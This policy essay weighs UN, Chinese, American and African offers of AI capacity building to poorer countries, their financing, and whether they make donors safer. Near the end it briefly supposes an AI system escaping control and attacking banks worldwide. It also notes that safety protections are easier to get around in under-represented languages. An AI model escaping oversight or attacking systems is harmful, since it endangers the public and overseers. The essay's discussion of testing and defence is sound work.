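Even if the United States and China agreed on how to check each other's AI companies, most other countries would still depend on AI systems they can't test. The United Nations and several governments have offered to help these countries through AI capacity building. Some of this help could also make richer countries safer. But most of the money offered would help people use AI, and much less would help governments notice when it goes wrong.

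### Four kinds of help

| Help | Example | Can other countries use it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | A course for government programmers | Only if graduates teach others or move |
| Data | Recorded and transcribed Hausa speech | Yes, once someone publishes it |
| Computing power | An hour on a cluster of AI chips | No |
| Testing and regulation | A unit that checks medical chatbots | Yes, if the unit shares its findings |

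Data comes closest to being a public good. Speech recordings that help a Nigerian clinic build a telephone advice service are just as useful to a company in Niger. In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on capacity building. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment, as we would expect from the free-rider problem.

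The panel also found that countries do not need to build the most advanced models. They can use existing systems, or adapt an openly available model at modest cost with rented computing power and good local data.

Computing power is a private good, but sharing it can still save money. Suppose three countries each need 100 chips for a third of the year. If they take turns, they can share 100 chips instead of buying 300 that sit idle most of the time.

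How much a testing unit helps other countries depends on whether it shares what it learns. If Kenyan testers find that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine in Swahili and warn the developer and Tanzania, patients in both countries are safer.

### The United Nations proposal

In September 2024 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". UN members asked Guterres how to finance AI capacity building, and he answered in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

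Guterres divided countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet, hardly any AI specialists and usually no national AI plan. Tier 1 countries have begun small trials in fields such as health and farming, and have basic computing equipment in universities or government offices. Countries in tier 4, the top tier, develop their own large models.

The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 by giving them a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This means enough skills, computing power, data and models to start experimenting safely, along with a national strategy and a role in international work on AI. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could support a first group of countries for two to four years.

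He did not say how many countries would be in that group. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for training, a modest computing cluster and some officials, but it is far too little to build the kind of data centres where companies train the most powerful models.

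Four years is also a short time to build institutions. The Marshall Plan worked best where recipients lacked only one thing, whereas tier 0 countries lack nearly everything on Guterres's list. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. According to a white paper described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), charitable funding has a similar problem because most grants last one to three years, while the institutions a country needs take a decade to build.

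Guterres's case for the fund was mostly about fairness and growth. He called capacity building "an investment in shared prosperity" rather than charity, because poorer countries would become new markets. He wanted a yearly public report on how recipients' AI capabilities and use had changed and how this had affected their development. Such a report could show whether the fund helped a country's farmers without showing whether it made anyone safer.

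### Ways to pay

Guterres wanted governments and charities to provide most of the money, but he also suggested several less familiar sources. Under one proposal, large technology companies would voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, the scheme would need to cover $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one. He cited a charge on airline tickets that had raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments can make airlines collect a ticket charge, whereas any technology company could refuse to donate and leave the others to pay.

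Another option is to borrow against donors' promises. The vaccine alliance Gavi gets some of its money this way. Governments make binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them so the money is available immediately. This makes sense for vaccines, because a child vaccinated today stays protected, but less for AI chips, which may be obsolete long before donors have finished paying for them. Training and language data should hold their value longer.

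Under a debt swap, a creditor cancels a loan if the borrower spends the same amount on AI. If the borrower was going to repay $10 million, it can now spend that money at home. But if it was never going to repay, the creditor gives up very little, and the borrower has to find $10 million for AI when it might have spent the money on schools.

Guterres also suggested paying grants only when countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. Good targets are hard to choose. He cited a German programme for officials as an example of successful training. More than 87% of its graduates had reportedly implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But a country can adopt a strategy without being able to test AI systems. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how many countries would have adopted one anyway.

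### What governments had promised by December 2026

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* reports that in July he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund.

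He next made the case in Barbados on 23 November, at an AI safety summit he hosted with Prime Minister Mia Mottley. Their closing declaration called for more investment in capacity building, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that it contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors, so the fund was still a proposal. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but nobody had agreed to pay for those either.

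Guterres has had more success with a network of training and research centres that countries nominate. More than 20 countries, including China, had offered centres by July (Global Issues' *Guterres*, 2026), and by November the network had 27 centres in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). A government can join by nominating a university it already funds, which costs much less than contributing to a common fund.

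The timing is also poor. Aid budgets were shrinking, and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

### Competing offers

| Offer | What countries would get | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| UN fund | Skills, data, computing power and help with a national strategy | $3 billion target |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China) | Membership and cooperation, alongside Chinese training | 29 founding signatories and 5,000 training places |
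| American AI Exports Program (US) | Packages of American chips, models and software | Depends on the deals |
| AI 10 Billion (African Development Bank and UN Development Programme) | Finance and preparation for AI projects | $1 billion a year for ten years |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in July 2026. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) lists 29 original signatories, and others have joined since. If China divided the 5,000 training places equally among those 29, each would get about 170, enough to staff a testing unit and several ministries but not to train a workforce.

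President Trump ordered the American programme's creation in July 2025. Companies put together complete packages, from chips and data centres to finished applications, and the government helps them find buyers and financing. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. Most of this is trade rather than aid, because the buyers pay for what they receive.

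The African initiative concentrates on jobs and productivity. allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) reported that when the two organisations launched it in February 2026, they hoped to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and help create up to 40 million jobs. By October, UNDP (2026) announced, they expected it to contribute to 25 million jobs for about the same total investment. That is about $400 a job, so little that the projection must depend heavily on other people's investment or on what businesses do with the technology. They plan to begin in five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

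### Public good or influence?

One sign that a donor is buying influence is that it could take the benefit back. A supplier can stop selling chips, cancel access to a model or refuse to repair a data centre, but nobody can withdraw a set of Hausa recordings that thousands of people have already copied. Training is in between, since graduates keep their skills but may prefer the equipment they learned on.

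By this standard, the American packages give the United States a good deal of influence, and Chinese training probably gives China some. Recipients can still benefit, as Europe did from Marshall aid that also served American interests. A hospital, for example, may get an excellent system from an American company. But a government should not describe such a deal as a contribution to a global public good.

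The UN's approach could also create dependence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that relying on private companies for infrastructure and expertise may strengthen the few firms whose power worries the panel. The fund could reduce this risk by paying for data and software that work with any supplier's equipment, but it would still have to buy or rent chips from one of a few suppliers.

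Competition between suppliers can lower prices for poorer countries, but it can also weaken safety conditions. If an American company sells a system only to governments that keep records of how people use it, and a Chinese company sets no conditions, some governments will buy from the Chinese company. The same could happen with the roles reversed. To avoid this, both sides would need to agree on a few minimum conditions, such as the buyer's right to test a system and switch it off.

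Mottley wants the second of these. Asked whether Barbados should have an emergency switch for the models it uses, she said the right to stop using a product must be a condition of buying it.

### Closing weak links

The main security argument for capacity building is that a problem nobody notices in one country can spread to others. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he took these figures from the World Development Report 2026. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have no team.

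This matters to richer countries because criminals can take over poorly protected computers in one country and use them to attack a bank in another. Suppose attacks through one poor country cost a donor's citizens $100 million a year, and a response team there would cost $2 million. The team would pay for itself if it prevented 2% of the damage.

Unlike smallpox, however, criminals look for the least protected country and can move their attacks there. If half of the attacks that the team stops start again from a neighbouring country, it has to stop 4% of attacks to break even. Response teams are therefore worth more if a whole region gets them at about the same time.

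Cybersecurity is also not a pure weakest-link good, because the country with the weakest defenses does not set an upper limit on everyone else's safety. A bank in Frankfurt can defend itself against attacks from anywhere, and it would need to even if every poor country had an excellent response team, because many attacks come from rich countries. Better teams abroad still reduce the danger.

Response teams may know nothing about testing AI. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel's July 2026 report warned that many developing countries depend on AI they can't inspect or audit. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the same report as saying that even specialist bodies for assessing AI remain "embryonic". A donor that wants warnings about AI would therefore need to pay for some testers as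 well as response teams.

### Safety in more languages

The panel's November brief gives another reason for richer countries to help. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and people can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Companies offer the same models in many countries, so a weakness in one language can matter far beyond where people speak it.

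The panel recommends tests written with native speakers, which are one thing poorer countries can supply better than rich ones. A laboratory in San Francisco can translate its English tests into Yoruba, but the translation may miss local slang or a medical question that only makes sense in Nigeria.

When testers find a weakness in a model, usually only the developer can fix it. Testers therefore need a confidential way to report serious weaknesses, since publishing the details before a repair could help people misuse the system. They also need enough influence to get the developer to act. A small country's complaint may have little effect, but twenty governments that use the same test and refuse to buy a system that fails it would be harder to ignore. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common testing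 framework with shared risk categories, which would make such joint pressure easier.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel for naming its funders, including Germany, Japan and Spain, without saying how much each gave or on what conditions. They said this was not evidence of improper influence. Outsiders can also check the claim about languages fairly easily by running the same tests on the same models.

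### Winning support for common rules

Countries that benefit from AI may be more willing to accept rules for it. The ozone fund helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, and nuclear assistance was part of the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fund for AI capacity building might similarly persuade governments to report AI incidents or keep records of who uses large data centres.

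Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Helping their officials understand a proposed agreement could stop some of these countries from signing promises they can't keep.

It is less clear how much their support would help. China and India were about to become major users of CFCs, but most tier 0 countries are not about to train powerful AI models. Developers trying to escape strict rules are most likely to go to countries with plenty of electricity, money and chips, such as the Gulf states, and those countries don't need a UN grant.

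Poorer countries have some power as customers. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration he sponsored, before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If many countries imposed such a condition, a company would lose a lot of business by refusing. But those countries would need people who could check whether the company was following the principles.

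Declarations alone are easy to obtain. Norway and Finland's call for control of the most advanced models had attracted 32 states and the European Commission by November 2026 without a capacity fund. A donor that pays for support should therefore ask for something more useful than a signature, such as a working incident reporting office.

### Where the danger comes from

The strongest evidence against the security argument is that so few countries build advanced AI, so teaching officials in Malawi to use AI will not stop a company in California from losing control of a model. The panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

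If 90% of the risk of an AI catastrophe came from developers in the United States and China, even a capacity programme that eliminated all risk from developers elsewhere would reduce the total by only a tenth. Funding for the verification research that those two countries need would target a much larger share of the risk.

Capacity building might still reduce the damage from a dangerous system after it escapes or reaches the wrong hands. If an AI system starts attacking banks around the world, the countries that notice first can warn the rest, wherever the system came from. This is an argument for funding response teams and testers, but it does little to justify paying for a chatbot that advises farmers, even a useful one.

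Some capacity building could even spread misuse. A student who learns to adapt an open model for farmers learns some of the skills needed to adapt it for fraud. A basic course adds little danger, because anyone with an internet connection can find similar lessons. A large cluster of advanced chips is more worrying, especially if nobody checks who uses it. Donors should leave out the most dangerous work rather than stop helping altogether, as with the IAEA's uranium projects.

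The UN fund would probably add very little to this risk, because $8 million a year does not buy enough computing power to train an advanced model. Large commercial chip exports deserve more attention. One regional pool could be safer than many national clusters, because its operator would have fewer machines to watch and could record the largest jobs.

A country that runs its payments, clinics and electricity grid with AI also has more to lose when a system fails. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that poorer countries needed to adopt it faster. Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, but both claims may be true. A government that takes them seriously should pay for testing before it connects AI to its grid.

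### What African researchers want

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and a member of the UN panel, says models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Berliner Zeitung reports that he is optimistic about improving them because more than 1,000 languages already have the basis to catch up. Khaleej Times reports that leading speech recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% in Yoruba.

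Marivate and others have shown that local researchers can do much of this work. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), by Wilhelmina Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, describes how volunteers across Africa, some with no formal training in the field, built translation tests for more than 30 languages. A donor could support work like this without building a data centre or sending foreign consultants.

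*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, is more directly about safety. It proposes an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system and a yearly forum under the African Union. The risks it discusses include faked videos that interfere with elections, job losses, and dependence on foreign companies that take African data.

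A donor that judged these proposals by its own security would fund some and not others. A European government would benefit from an African safety institute that shared its warnings. It would gain much less from preventing a faked video from deciding a local election in Ghana, although that could matter far more to Ghanaians. If donors fund only what protects them, the African institutes they pay for will do safety testing for rich countries.

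### Paying for safety and paying for need

The spending most likely to make donors safer is on response teams, AI testers and tests in local languages. If the cost guesses below are roughly right, these would take up a fairly small part of the proposed fund.

| Purchase | Assumed cost | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Response teams in 25 low-income countries | $2 million a year each | $200 million |
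| AI testing units in 92 vulnerable countries | $1 million a year each | $368 million |
| Native-speaker tests in 100 languages | $500,000 each | $50 million |
| **Total** | | **$618 million** |

This is about a fifth of $3 billion. The figure could easily be wrong by half, but it suggests that donors interested only in security don't need to wait for the whole fund. A few could start with the language tests, which are cheap and useful to every country that uses the same models.

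Present evidence does not show that general training, computing power or money for businesses to adopt AI makes anyone safer. The case for funding them rests on need, and it can be strong. For example, a nurse with no doctor nearby might save lives with a good diagnostic tool. But donors who fund AI for this reason have to weigh it against other ways of helping poor people.

If a malaria programme can save a life for $5,000, $750 million a year, a quarter of the $3 billion target, could save 150,000 lives a year. To justify the same budget, an AI programme would have to do at least as much good. Some projects might, particularly in health, but a cluster of chips with nobody trained to use it would not. The comparison matters especially now because health aid is falling and a donor might take the money for AI from clinics.

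Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports Gill's warning that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". The managers of a fund that needs quick results will therefore be tempted to choose the more advanced of the eligible countries, and the poorest may again have to wait.

### How to tell if it works

Donors could measure the security benefits of some of this work much better than they can measure the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers can assess response teams by counting how many hijacked computers in a country are attacking others, and how long each stays active after someone reports it. If there isn't enough money for every region to start at once, donors could choose the order by lottery and compare the first regions with those still waiting. They should also watch neighbouring countries, in case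 the attackers have moved there.

The best measure of language tests is whether models become safer. Testers could record how often a model refuses dangerous requests in each language, report the failures privately, and repeat the test a few months later with new questions, since a developer might fix only the examples it has seen. If the gap between English and other languages doesn't shrink, donors should ask whether the tests are poor or the companies are ignoring them.

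Testing units are harder to judge, because a year without reported incidents may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. Independent examiners could give each unit a system with known faults and count how many it finds. They could also run surprise simulations of an incident and time how long a useful warning takes to reach other countries.

Projects justified by need require different evidence. For a farming service, researchers should compare the incomes of farmers who get it with those of similar farmers who don't. Counting downloads or training certificates would show only that people had received the help.
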